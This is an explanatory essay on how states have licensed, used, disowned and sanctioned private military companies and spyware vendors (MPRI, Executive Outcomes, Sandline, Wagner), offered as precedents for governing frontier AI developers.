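# Commercial spyware firms and private military companies as precedents for governing AI developers

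## How states buy force and intrusion from private firms

Private military companies sell armed force, military training or operational support. Commercial spyware firms sell governments software that secretly takes control of a phone or computer. Both kinds of firm sell coercive capability, which is the means to use force against people or states or to break into their devices and networks. For more than thirty years, governments have decided what such firms may sell, hired them, and occasionally punished them. That record is an obvious source of precedents for governing a new kind of supplier.

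AI developers are the new suppliers. Their frontier models, the most capable of their time, can help an operator break into computer systems, and armed forces want them too. In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier barred from government procurement because its product endangers government systems. Anthropic had prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, treats the dispute as one case of a wider shift from states to companies of the technology, data and talent that defence and intelligence agencies need.

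States hired soldiers long before there was a norm against it. According to Singer's *Corporate Warriors* (2001), which offered the first general theory of the modern industry, private contractors raised the overwhelming majority of the forces in the Thirty Years' War. By the twentieth century, states raised most of their own forces, and those who still fought for pay were mostly freelancers. After the Cold War, armies shed more than six million people in the 1990s and the great powers lost interest in many distant wars. Companies hired the unemployed soldiers and filled the gap. Singer put the industry's yearly revenue at up to $100 billion, a rough estimate because the industry was secretive.

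### What the two industries sell

Singer sorts military firms by how close they come to the fighting. Provider firms fight or command troops who do. His standard example is Executive Outcomes, a South African company that went into battle for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. Consulting firms train and advise but leave the fighting to the client. Vinnell, an American firm, signed a $77 million contract to train Saudi forces in the mid-1970s, and MPRI, a company staffed by retired US officers, had more than 12,000 former officers on call. Support firms handle supply, transport and maintenance, as Brown & Root did for US troops in Kosovo under a $1 billion contract.

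Singer draws the line between providers and consultants at the "trigger finger", but this doesn't quite fit his own account. He counts AirScan among the firms with battlefield capabilities because it can fly reconnaissance, although that involves no trigger, and he concedes that a consultant can change the course of a war without firing a shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the Geneva Conventions, says in its *Questions and answers on the Montreux Document* that no standard definition separates private military companies from private security companies.

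Spyware vendors sell something narrower than private military companies do. RUSI's *From Drones to Data* (2025), a commentary from a London defence institute, describes firms that develop intrusion tools and sell them to governments and other clients, who choose the targets and operate the tools themselves. One such tool is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to state agencies. These tools often depend on zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The intrusion market is the trade in zero-days, finished spyware and hacking services among vendors, brokers, investors and governments.

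A military company sends people, who can refuse an order, commit a crime, get killed or go home. A spyware vendor delivers a tool, and whoever holds it can use it from an office against a phone in another country. When asked about abuses, vendors answer that they only supplied the tool and the customer chose the target.

### License, use, disown, sanction

Governments license, use, disown and sanction these firms. In 1994 the US State Department licensed MPRI to advise the Croatian army. Before the 1999 air war over Kosovo, private firms supplied the American members of the international observer mission there. Singer says states choose a firm over an official covert operation for plausible deniability, the ability to disown an act they ordered or allowed without being caught in a lie. Russia's dealings with the Wagner group made this the best-known use of such firms. In a less well-known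 example, the US contractor DynCorp lost several aircraft and employees to rebel fire in Colombia around 2000 with no public outcry in the United States. In 2021 the United States sanctioned NSO Group by putting it on a trade blacklist.

A single government may do several of these things to one company. Executive Outcomes reportedly kept Nelson Mandela's government informed of its operations and shared intelligence with it. In 1998 the same government brought in a law that many of its officials later described as a way to close the company down.

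A state's interests depend on its role in the sale. The home state, where the firm is based, decides whether the sale goes ahead by granting or refusing an export licence. The client state buys the capability and uses it. Third states take no part in the sale but are harmed by it, and they can expect little redress, as Singer's account of the Israeli firm Hod Hahanit shows. The firm trained Colombian paramilitaries who later had a hand in the murder of two presidential candidates and the bombing of a civilian airliner. An Israeli court fined the firm's president $13,400.

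ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2008), a statement of states' duties towards military and security companies, divides states slightly differently, into contracting states, territorial states (where the firm operates), home states and all others. These categories suit guards and trainers, who must be physically present where they work. They fit spyware less well, because the victim may live in a country where neither the vendor nor the client has ever had a physical presence.

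### What an export licence checks

An export licence is a government's permission for a firm to supply a controlled item or service to a named foreign customer, and the exporting firm applies for it. In the United States, the State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other military items and "defense services" such as training a foreign army. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

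An item on the US Munitions List needs an export licence for almost any destination. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, the need for a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its end use, and many exports need none. The Commerce Department can also single out particular parties. Its Entity List names foreign parties that US firms may not supply without a licence, and it can send a company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for specified exports. Spyware falls mostly under dual-use controls. The states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which agree on common control lists, added systems for delivering intrusion software in 2013, and the dual-use rules of the European Union and the United States cover spyware.

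The political scientist Deborah Avant gives the fullest account of how military services are licensed in *Selling Security*, which describes the ITAR process as it stood around 2001. The State Department's trade-controls office invited comments from the regional bureau, the political-military bureau, the country's desk officer and sometimes the human rights bureau. Lethal training received closer scrutiny than non-lethal training. Applications to serve embargoed countries were supposed to be refused, those to provide harmless services to unrestricted countries were likely to be approved quickly, and an assistant secretary decided the cases in between. Congress received advance notice only of services contracts worth more than $50 million. In practice, the offices consulted varied from one application to the next, and the human rights bureau once saw a firm's request only when the firm applied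 a second time.

Government control weakened quickly after approval. Avant found no requirement in the ITAR to report on how a service contract went. A separate programme made 410 end-use checks in fiscal year 2001, and 71 came back unfavourable. The officials in charge did not see policing as their job. After AirScan employees coordinated air strikes in Colombia that killed civilians, including nine children, someone asked a State Department official whether his office would pursue the employees. He answered that "our job is to protect Americans, not investigate Americans".

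In any case, no licence could have controlled some of the consequences. Several Croatian soldiers whom MPRI had trained resigned and joined the rebel Kosovo Liberation Army, and one of them became its commander. Revoking the licence to train the Croatian army could not have undone what those soldiers had learned. The problem is more immediate with spyware, because the licensing authority can examine the customer, the country and the stated purpose before the sale, but the customer chooses the targets afterwards, usually in secret.

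### Why a contractor is seldom a mercenary

Newspapers and governments often call private military contractors mercenaries. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, defines the term narrowly. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists six conditions, and a person must meet all of them.

A former US soldier whom an American firm sent to Iraq in 2003 to guard officials and convoys may not meet the definition of a mercenary. He must have been specially recruited to fight in the conflict, but his contract was for guard work. He must also take a direct part in hostilities. Protecting a diplomat from kidnappers normally does not count, while defending an army depot against enemy troops probably does, so the answer may change from one shift to the next. Private gain must be his essential motive, and a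 party to the conflict must have promised him, directly or through someone else, substantially more than its own soldiers of similar rank get. The pay is easy to show, since Singer reports that company employees tend to earn two to ten times their military wage. The motive is harder to prove, because he can always say that he went for his country.

He easily meets the last two conditions, since he does not belong to a party's armed forces and no outside state sent him as a soldier on official duty. But the definition excludes nationals of a party to the conflict, and he is American, so he falls outside it regardless of the other conditions.

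A South African on the same team would meet the nationality condition, so whether he counted as a mercenary would depend on the vaguer conditions about fighting and motive. The client could remove any doubt by enlisting him, since a foreigner who joins the armed forces of a party is not a mercenary either. The men of Executive Outcomes did fight, but they also fall outside the definition because their wars in Angola and Sierra Leone were internal and, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes, the definition applies only in international armed conflicts. The definition is easy to escape, which is the point of an old joke repeated in a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

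Meeting the legal definition of a mercenary has limited consequences. A captured mercenary has no right to prisoner-of-war status, but being a mercenary does not in itself breach the Geneva Conventions. Two separate treaties make it a crime. Spyware engineers take no direct part in hostilities by selling software, so "cyber mercenary" is a figure of speech, and RUSI itself calls the concept contested.

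Because a ban on mercenaries did not cover the companies, efforts to regulate them took other forms. Avant's *Governance Shifts in Security* traces the change from 2005, when the Swiss government and the ICRC began to bring governments, firms and civil society groups together. The talks produced the Montreux Document, which restates existing law and creates no new obligations, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs acknowledges. A code of conduct for the companies followed, and then technical standards that a client can write into a contract. Avant thinks this patchwork has checked a decline in the companies' behaviour, but admits it has not curbed the industry's growth. RUSI objects that the patchwork was designed with physical security in mind and does not squarely address offensive cyber work.

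### Who controls the hired force

Anyone who hires someone else to act for them faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent has its own interests and usually knows more about what it is doing than the principal, who cannot watch all the time. In war, monitoring is harder and mistakes do more harm. In 1994 the government of Sierra Leone hired Gurkha Security Guards, a firm made up mainly of Nepalese soldiers, to help against a rebellion. After rebels killed its commander in an ambush, the firm broke its contract and its employees left the country. The government had no effective military option until it found another company.

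Defenders of the industry reply that a firm which runs away ruins its reputation. Singer answers that many of these deals are one-off games, in which the short-term incentive to leave can outweigh any later punishment. The Gurkha case partly supports both sides. The firm lost most of its business afterwards, but that did not help Sierra Leone. In the spyware trade, the chain has an extra link. The home state relies on the vendor to choose its customers well, the vendor relies on the customer to choose its targets well, and neither the state nor the vendor can easily see how the customer uses the spyware.

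Singer writes mostly from the buyer's side. Avant asks more broadly how a market for force affects a state's control over it. She divides control into three kinds, and one can increase while another decreases. Functional control concerns whether force serves the government's aims. Political control concerns who gets to decide, and whether hiring a firm shifts power between, for example, a president and a legislature. Social control concerns how well those who use force reflect the values of the society around them, including the shared belief that only states may legitimately use force. Her book *The Market for Force* (2005) draws the three kinds from earlier debates among scholars of civil-military relations, who had each measured control differently.

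She argues that a state cannot maximize all three kinds of control at once. The United States buys from its military companies on a large scale, and by 2001 the Pentagon had more contract workers than civilian employees. Functional control is good because firms that want the next contract follow American policy, and Washington can change a foreign war without sending troops. But political control weakens. The executive runs the contracts and licences, Congress learns little, and the firms gain influence over the policy under which officials judge them. Other states lose control as well. In Iraq the United States hired South African companies even though South Africa held that its law forbade the export of such services.

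South Africa's 1998 law kept companies out of its foreign policy and defended the principle that force belongs to the state, but the government lost track of the companies. Executive Outcomes closed within a year of the law, but its people moved to other firms, some of them abroad or operating in secret. By March 2000 fewer than a handful of companies had applied for a licence, and the first successful prosecution came only in 2003.

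Avant's argument about South Africa relies on evidence that can be counted. Her evidence that US firms behaved well abroad is weaker because it comes largely from interviews with company staff and with officials who had licensed or hired the firms, and neither group had much incentive to criticize them. She also mentions the contract interrogators implicated in the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, whose case does not fit the argument that customer pressure restrains firms.

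Her mechanism, in which purchasing disciplines a firm, also works only if the firm needs the purchaser. Kris argues that the traditional defence contractor depended on sales to the US government and the foreign militaries it approved, whereas Microsoft or Amazon earns its money from civilian and foreign customers and can afford to refuse. He adds that such companies now sell continuing services more than finished equipment, which makes it harder for them to disclaim responsibility for what the state does with their products and gives them more reason to set their own terms.

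## MPRI, Executive Outcomes and Sandline in the 1990s

The best-known military firms of the 1990s faced very different policies at home. The United States licensed MPRI, a company of retired American officers. South Africa passed a law with Executive Outcomes in mind. Britain had no licensing system for military services, so Sandline International, which the former British Army officer Tim Spicer ran from London, could take a contract in a foreign war without asking the Foreign Office.

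### MPRI and the Croatian offensive

In 1991 the UN Security Council banned deliveries of weapons and military equipment to Yugoslavia. The ban still covered Croatia in March 1994, when its defence minister, Gojko Šušak, went to Washington to ask for military help. According to *How ‘Operation Storm’ Destabilized the Balkans*, an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, the embargo prevented Pentagon officials from helping him, so they referred him to MPRI. SourceWatch, a wiki, dates the training contract to November 1994, during a UN-monitored ceasefire.

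The embargo left room for a licence because teaching is neither a weapon nor equipment. According to the Antiwar.com article, however, the embargo also barred private organisations from advising on planning, intelligence, strategy or tactics. MPRI said it taught officers about leadership, management and the place of an army in a democracy, and had nothing to do with battle plans. That work would have been allowed under either reading.

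In August 1995 the Croatian army launched Operation Storm and within days retook the Krajina, a region that Serb rebels had held since 1991. Most of the Serb population fled. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US mercenaries accused of abetting genocide* summarises a class action that Krajina Serbs later brought in a federal court in Chicago. The plaintiffs alleged that MPRI had trained and equipped the Croatian army and designed the battle plan. They demanded billions of dollars from MPRI and from L-3 Communications, which had bought the firm in 2000 for $40 million.

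The request, the contract and MPRI's presence in Croatia before the offensive are well established. MPRI's alleged role in the battle plan is not, since a complaint contains only one side's allegations and MPRI has always denied the charge. Nine months is a short time to remake an army by classroom teaching, so MPRI may have done more than teach, or the Croatians may have mostly improved by themselves since 1991. In 2015 the International Court of Justice rejected Serbia's claim that the offensive amounted to genocide, but MPRI's role was not at issue in the case. The licensing system could not have settled the question either, because the licence carried no duty to report. If an instructor had moved from teaching leadership to discussing the coming attack, nobody would have had to record it.

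### Executive Outcomes and the South African ban

Executive Outcomes sold combat openly. Angola's government hired it in 1993 to fight UNITA, a rebel movement that many of the company's men had fought alongside as South African soldiers. Commonly cited, unaudited estimates are about 500 men and $40 million a year for Angola, and up to about 300 men and $35 million over 21 months for Sierra Leone, where the company arrived in 1995. The dollar figures probably understate the price, because businesses linked to the company also acquired diamond interests in both countries.

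In Angola, government forces recovered oil and diamond areas, and UNITA signed a peace agreement in November 1994. The army was also buying weapons heavily, so Executive Outcomes was not solely responsible for these gains. The company's effect is easier to see in Sierra Leone. Rebels of the Revolutionary United Front had come close to the capital, Freetown, in 1995. The company drove them back and retook diamond fields, and the country held elections in 1996, which Ahmed Tejan Kabbah won. But Angola returned to full-scale war in 1998, and soldiers overthrew Kabbah in May 1997, a few months after the company had left. Admirers of Executive Outcomes cite the coup as proof of the company's value. The coup also suggests that Kabbah's government had relied on hired security and had little of its own once the contract ended.

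South Africa's Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998 prohibits "mercenary activity" and requires authorisation for other military services. It defines mercenary activity as direct participation as a combatant in armed conflict for private gain. This is much broader than the Geneva definition, which requires a comparison of pay and excludes nationals of a party to the conflict. Everything short of combat counts as "foreign military assistance", including advice, training, logistics, intelligence, recruitment and medical support. A firm needs authorisation before it offers such help and approval again for the agreement itself. A cabinet committee on arms exports considers the application, and the defence minister decides. Grounds for refusal include danger to human rights or to regional peace. The Act applies to South Africans wherever they work, so moving a contract offshore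 does not by itself make it lawful.

Executive Outcomes announced that it would close on 1 January 1999. Officials credited the Act, while the company cited improving law and order in Africa, which is hard to take seriously given the fighting in Angola and Sierra Leone that winter. A shortage of customers probably mattered as well. The company had left Angola around the start of 1996, after American pressure on the Angolan government, and Sierra Leone a year later, after a peace agreement required it to leave. Its next job, in Papua New Guinea, lasted only weeks. The company had therefore lost its main sources of income before the Act, and nobody can say whether it would have survived without it.

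### Sandline in Papua New Guinea

Separatists on the island of Bougainville had fought the government of Papua New Guinea since 1989 and had shut down a large copper mine. About 20,000 people had died, one islander in seven, according to The Independent. In June 1996 the army tried to capture the rebel leaders in an operation that cost $10 million and ended with the rebels holding five soldiers prisoner. The Independent reported that Australia, the former colonial power, was reluctant to help, and the government turned to Sandline.

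Papua New Guinea and Sandline signed the contract on 31 January 1997. The Commission of Inquiry's *Initial Report of the Commission Inquiry into Transparency in Government Dealings* gives the fee as US$36 million in two equal instalments. Newspapers gave other totals, but the inquiry, conducted by a Papua New Guinean judge and two magistrates, had the contract. Sandline was to supply helicopter gunships, rockets, ammunition and about 70 men, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Mercenary scandal continues to plague Papua New Guinea government* (1998), a hostile account. Sandline subcontracted the aircraft, equipment and training to Executive Outcomes, according to Sheppard's *Foot Soldiers of the New World Order*, and the South Africans were training local troops by early February.

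The law required a public tender for a purchase of this size. The finance minister could waive the requirement only for transactions of up to 500,000 kina, and the contract was worth about 50 million. He signed a certificate that divided the contract into a hundred notional parcels of 500,000 kina and waived the requirement for each. The Commission of Inquiry found that he had exceeded his power and that the head of state should have signed any contract above five million kina. The government's lawyers conceded that the law made no provision for secret military operations. The commission had some sympathy, since no government would advertise a raid for tender, but held that the law still applied. In Avant's terms, the contract promised functional control at the expense of political control, because a handful of ministers had hired a private military force without the checks required for far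 smaller purchases.

Australian newspapers broke the story in February, according to *Challenging the State*, a book from the Australian National University. The army's commander, Brigadier General Jerry Singirok, then turned against the contract. Devpolicy Blog's *A matter of conscience* (2023), a review of his memoir, traces his suspicions to a meeting in Hong Kong between ministers and Sandline executives soon after the first $18 million was paid, and to sudden trading in the mining company's dormant shares. The first of two inquiries strongly suspected that people at the meeting, or interests close to them, were behind some of that trading, but neither established it. In public, Singirok said the government was overpaying Sandline while his soldiers earned minimal wages. The Los Angeles Times' *Government Halts Mercenary Contract* reported that soldiers mutinied, four days of protest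 left five people seriously injured, and Prime Minister Julius Chan suspended the contract. Chan stepped down in March 1997 and lost his seat in June.

Sandline still wanted its second instalment, and in October 1998 an international tribunal ordered Papua New Guinea to pay it more than $22 million. The tribunal rejected the argument that the contract was void under the country's own law. The ruling brought the government's total bill, including the money it had already paid, to about $40 million. That was more than the original price, even though the attack never took place.

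### Sandline in Sierra Leone

Kabbah spent the months after the coup in exile in Conakry, the capital of neighbouring Guinea, and the British High Commissioner, Peter Penfold, went with him. In October 1997 the Security Council imposed an arms embargo, which Britain had helped to draft, on Sierra Leone. The British order implementing the embargo made supplying arms to "any persons connected with Sierra Leone", including Kabbah, a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

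British officials and ministers nevertheless kept describing the measure as an embargo on the junta. According to the official inquiry, as quoted in the August 1998 commentary *The Arms for Sierra Leone Affair*, they did think of the junta as the main target, and they wanted to avoid awkwardness with Nigeria, which led a regional force prepared to use arms against the junta. As a result, Penfold believed that the embargo left Kabbah free to buy weapons, and Sandline apparently did too.

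On 19 December 1997 Kabbah showed Penfold a draft contract under which a company called Blackstone would give Sandline up to $10 million for arms, equipment and training. Sir John Kerr, the Foreign Office's most senior official, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that his department knew of this by 2 February at the latest, and that ministers should have heard at once but did not (*Minutes of Evidence*, 1998). In February Sandline shipped 30 tonnes of weapons and ammunition. Nigerian forces took Freetown that month, and the inquiry later concluded that Sandline and its arms had played little or no part.

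Customs officers had begun to investigate Sandline when its solicitor wrote to the Foreign Secretary, Robin Cook, on 24 April 1998. According to The Herald's *Arms firm hits back*, the letter claimed that Penfold had suggested the offer to Kabbah and that the firm had fully briefed government representatives in person and by telephone. Cook denied that anyone in London had approved. He told Parliament in May, as Hansard's *Sierra Leone* records, that Foreign Office officials had met Spicer only once. Sandline had told them that someone else was planning to ship arms and asked about the legal position. An official read out the Security Council resolution and confirmed that it covered everyone connected with the country.

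Customs dropped the case in May. In a statement quoted in The Herald's *Fight back by Cook over arms shipment*, it conceded that offences might have been committed but said the circumstances leading up to the supply made a prosecution unfair and likely to fail. Customs sources were blunter in The Independent's *Ministers accused of wrecking case against Sandline*, saying they thought no jury would convict after Tony Blair had called the affair a "hoo-hah" and praised Penfold. Cook replied that Blair had been referring to the wild allegations around the case and had never excused a breach of the embargo.

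Sir Thomas Legg, a lawyer and retired senior civil servant, and Sir Robin Ibbs, a former industrialist, then investigated. They interviewed seven ministers and 49 officials and reported in July. Hansard (1998) records Cook reading out their main findings. They found that no minister or Africa department official had encouraged or approved the shipment. Penfold had been incautious with Spicer and had given Sandline "a degree of approval for which he had no authority". Legg and Ibbs attributed most of the trouble to overwork and poor communication. Warnings had reached the Foreign Office and gone astray, and staff had destroyed at least one defence intelligence report before the official responsible saw it.

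The finding partly supported both sides. The Queen's representative had encouraged Sandline, but the government had not decided anything. Whether Sandline acted in good faith depends largely on what happened at its meeting with officials. If Cook's account is right, Spicer heard the embargo read out before the arms left, and a firm confident of official approval had no obvious reason to attribute the plan to someone else. But that account came from the officials whose conduct was in question.

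The Legg and Ibbs inquiry took its evidence in private, which annoyed the opposition. The Foreign Affairs Committee ran its own investigation but could not see intelligence material or question the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), so it said it could not reach unequivocal conclusions. It did blame ministers for the misleading descriptions of the embargo. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Sierra Leone* (1999) accepted an assurance that MI6 had no part in the affair and had only two incidental contacts with Sandline and Executive Outcomes in late 1997. It also found that such firms sometimes used informal contacts and former intelligence officers on their staff to give a false impression of official endorsement.

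Cook then barred his staff from meeting private military firms without permission and required a full written record of any meeting. The Foreign Affairs Committee asked for a consultation paper on regulating the industry, which the government published late, in February 2002. Eighteen months later, *Private Military Companies* (O'Brien 2003) reported that the government had put off regulation for more consultation.

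### Does a licence give influence without commitment?

MPRI's work in Croatia is the best evidence for the claim. Washington helped a friendly army, or at least was believed to have done so, without sending troops or equipment. But Washington's influence over MPRI was greatest before it issued the licence. Afterwards it could threaten to withdraw permission, but it had little way of knowing when it should. The licence also tied the United States to MPRI, since anyone who blamed the firm for what happened in the Krajina could point out that the State Department had approved its work.

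Britain was drawn into the Sandline affair even though it had issued the firm no licence. Because no document set out what the government had permitted, Sandline could cite a conversation with a diplomat as approval, and the government needed an inquiry to answer the claim. The claim also contributed to the collapse of a criminal case. A licence would at least have established what the government had approved, and on this evidence licences do that more dependably than they give a government influence over a war.

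### Did the South African ban move the business abroad?

Some of it moved with the men who left Executive Outcomes for other firms. In 2015 the company's founder, Eeben Barlow, was leading another firm whose men trained and accompanied Nigerian troops fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram.

The South African law cannot have caused all of the movement, because the business had a base abroad before Parliament acted. *Marketing the new 'Dogs of War'*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes Executive Outcomes and Sandline as two names for one group of British and South African businessmen and former officers. Sheppard places the group's offices in London and Pretoria. Sandline was a Bahamas company, and it had hired Executive Outcomes for Bougainville more than a year before the Act. The owners could already sign contracts elsewhere, so they did not need to flee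 a ban. Spyware vendors later copied this arrangement and had less to move.

The business did not flourish in Britain either. Sandline closed in April 2004. In its closing notice, reproduced on the website *Sandline Crisis*, the company blamed a general lack of government support for private military companies. Britain had still not banned or licensed its services. A company that sold combat to weak governments seems to have needed stronger governments to at least tolerate it, and Sandline had lost much of that tolerance in Britain after the Sierra Leone affair.

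## Wagner and the use of deniable forces

The Russian state and the Wagner group both denied their connection for years, whereas Sandline had claimed an official approval that the British government denied giving. Wagner emerged during the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014 under Dmitry Utkin, a former special forces officer. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a St Petersburg businessman with state catering contracts, ran and financed it. He sued journalists who linked him to the group, then admitted in September 2022 that he had founded it.

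### What plausible deniability means

The standard definition of covert operations comes from NSC 10/2, a 1948 directive of the US National Security Council. It described them as operations planned so that outsiders could not see the government's responsibility, and so that the government could plausibly disclaim it if someone uncovered them. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that such definitions treat two questions as one: whether people can see who the sponsor is, and whether the sponsor admits it. An operation is plausibly deniable if the sponsor is neither visible nor acknowledged, and implausibly deniable if people can see the sponsor but the sponsor still refuses to admit its role.

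By 1964, British officials had drawn a similar distinction between "untraceable" and "deniable" operations. An operation was untraceable if nobody would suspect Britain, or at worst nobody could prove its part. In a deniable operation there might be respectable evidence against Britain, but ministers judged that they could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations.

Deniability can help a government in four ways. It can help the government avoid legal responsibility, because a claimant has to prove that the state was behind the act. It can hide casualties at home, because dead contractors do not appear in the army's figures. It can limit escalation, because a rival who treats the attackers as freelancers is under less pressure to strike back at the state. It can also help the government evade a domestic ban. In the 1980s, after the US Congress cut off military aid to the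 contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, Reagan administration officials used private intermediaries to keep the rebels supplied.

Each gain depends on a different audience, so a denial that no foreign government believes may still work on voters or in court.

### The battle near Khasham

In early 2018 the Euphrates roughly separated two sets of forces near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Russia and the Syrian government operated mainly to the west. American troops and their local partner, the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, operated to the east, where they held a gas plant near the town of Khasham. American and Russian officers could warn each other of movements over a telephone "deconfliction line". Militias allied with the Syrian government had tried to negotiate a handover of the gas field and failed, according to The National Interest's *Did Russia and America Almost Go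 to War in Syria?*

American officers then watched troops and equipment gather for about a week. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air campaign, said in U.S. Central Command's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018) that his side used the telephone line to remind the Russians that American and partner troops held the position. He said the attackers opened fire with artillery and tanks on the evening of 7 February, and 300 to 500 men advanced on foot. They faced about 40 American special operations troops and their Syrian partners, according to The War Horse's *Special Forces Soldiers Reveal First Details of Battle*.

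The Americans immediately called the Russians again. The Russians replied that they had no forces there, Defense Secretary James Mattis told reporters in the US Department of Defense's *Media Availability with Secretary Mattis*. American commanders approved air strikes after the calls. Bombers, drones, helicopters and ground artillery hit the attackers for more than three hours, until the survivors retreated west. US officials estimated about 100 dead.

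Mattis gave the Russian answer more weight in April. He told the Senate that the Russian high command had "assured us it was not their people" and that he had then ordered the force annihilated, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Mattis on Russian Mercenaries in Syria* (2018). Harrigian had said that the ground commander made the decision under the rules for self-defence. The accounts are compatible, but Harrigian's suggests that the Americans would have returned fire whatever the Russians said. The assurance probably had more effect on how long and how heavily the Americans kept firing.

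The Russian government's account changed over the next two weeks. President Putin's spokesman first said that Russian citizens might be in Syria but were not part of the armed forces, as DW reported in *The mysterious Russian casualties in Syria*. On 15 February the foreign ministry conceded that five Russians, none of them military personnel, might have died, and called higher figures disinformation, according to RFE/RL's *Five Russian Fighters May Have Been Killed In U.S. Strikes In Syria*. Five days later it admitted that the fighting had injured several dozen. Some outlets claimed up to 200 Russian dead. The Moscow Times' *Russia Admits to 'Dozens' of Casualties in Syria Clashes* (2018) reported both that figure and the official one without endorsing either, and nobody has published a verified count.

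Russia's clearest gain was limiting escalation, but it needed American help. On 13 February Harrigian refused to speculate about who the attackers were, and he said no when a reporter asked whether he had been told to keep quiet to lower tensions with Russia. By the next day the Pentagon believed that Russian contractors were among the dead, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Just Security's *The Early Edition* (2018). On 22 February a spokeswoman for the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) still declined to speculate. The denial also left Wagner's men unprotected, since Russia could not ask the Americans to spare a force that it said it did not have.

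Russia was less successful at hiding its casualties. It delayed the news and obscured the numbers in the weeks before a presidential election, but the foreign ministry had to revise its account twice within two weeks. Russia did keep the dead out of the army's losses by describing them as "not military personnel".

Legal responsibility was never tested because nobody brought a claim, though there may have been evidence for one. War History Online's *200-300 Casualties Estimated After U.S. Troops and Russian Mercenaries Clashed* describes a Washington Post report on intercepted communications, in which unnamed sources alleged that a Russian minister had been involved in the attack. Russian officials denied authorising anything.

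On the domestic ban, the foreign ministry said that the men had gone to Syria of their own will and that it was not the ministry's place to judge whether their decisions were legal (statement reposted by the blogger mdoronin, 2018, in *Dozens of Russian, CIS citizens killed & injured in recent clashes*). Russia therefore benefited from a trade that its law did not allow, without having to defend it. It benefited mostly because prosecutors left Wagner alone, and a denial abroad added little.

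### How Russia lost control

Article 359 of Russia's criminal code makes it a crime to recruit, train or finance mercenaries, or to fight as one. Private military companies have no legal status in Russia. The authorities could enforce the ban when they wanted to. In 2014 a Moscow court convicted two organisers of the Slavonic Corps, a group Utkin had served in, which had taken Russians to fight in Syria the year before.

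Wagner's illegality gave the Kremlin a hold over the group, since prosecutors could act at any time. But it also left the state without the ordinary means of control that Singer and Avant describe, such as a licence to revoke or a published contract to enforce. Control depended instead on money, supplies and Prigozhin's standing with Putin.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and soon needed infantry. That summer Prigozhin began touring prisons, offering convicts a pardon in return for six months at the front. In December the White House estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, of whom 40,000 were convicts. Prigozhin could not release or pardon prisoners himself, so he must have had the cooperation of the prison service and the president. In March 2023 parliament extended the penalties for "discrediting" the army to cover volunteer fighters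 such as Wagner's, although the law did not recognise the group.

Wagner did most of the fighting for Bakhmut, a city in eastern Ukraine, and Prigozhin announced its capture on 20 May 2023. He put his dead at about 20,000, roughly half of them convicts. By then he was no longer hiding casualties. He filmed himself beside the bodies of his men and blamed the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, for withholding shells. The state relied on Prigozhin for its only major advance that winter, and he relied on the state for ammunition. This was a principal-agent problem in which the agent had an army and a large online audience.

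In June the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused. On 23 June he accused the ministry of attacking his camps, and by the next morning his men held the southern military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. A column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, and Wagner shot down several military aircraft on the way. Then Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered a deal. The column turned back, and the authorities dropped the charges.

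Putin admitted to soldiers in the Kremlin on 27 June 2023 that the state had fully funded Wagner, and said it had paid just over 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. In January 2020 he had said that any Russians fighting in Libya neither represented the Russian state nor received money from it. The 2022–23 payments do not prove that he was lying then, because they cover only a year in which Wagner was fighting openly in Ukraine. In July 2023 he told the newspaper Kommersant that Wagner did not exist, because Russia had no law on private military organisations.

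Prigozhin, Utkin and everyone else on board died when their private jet crashed north-west of Moscow on 23 August 2023. Western officials suspected an assassination. The Kremlin denied it, and Putin later suggested that hand grenades had exploded inside the aircraft. No independent investigation has established the cause.

### From Wagner to Africa Corps

The defence ministry set up Africa Corps to take over Wagner's work in Africa. Its troops began arriving in Mali in January 2025 and formally replaced Wagner there in June, according to Amnesty International in allAfrica's *In Mali, From the Wagner Group to Africa Corps* (2026). Amnesty describes the new force as under the Kremlin's direct control and asks whether impunity for abuses will continue. Ukrainian military intelligence put its strength at 6,180 in July 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Гучний розгром і втрата територій* (2026), a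 Ukrainian news report. It also claimed that the force has lost territory to Malian rebels because commanders must clear their moves with Moscow. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to belittle the force, but one would expect tighter control to slow decisions.

The Russian state has not taken over all of Wagner's business either. Parens argues in *Russia's Bumpy Road to El Dorado* that neither Wagner nor Africa Corps ever gained control of Mali's gold mines. According to several accounts, Mali instead paid Wagner about $10.8 million a month, but Parens considers this estimate very hard to verify.

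The Central African Republic has kept Wagner, which arrived in 2018 to support President Faustin-Archange Touadéra and received lucrative gold and diamond contracts. Clery and Beloumou Olomo's *In C.Africa, Russia's Wagner Group muscles in on daily life* calls the country Wagner's last bastion and says the group now also makes beer and vodka there. In August 2025 Russia asked the government to replace Wagner with Africa Corps and to pay in cash, according to the Associated Press and HotNews.ro's *În interiorul ultimului bastion Wagner din Africa*. The government thought Wagner was more effective and preferred to pay in minerals.

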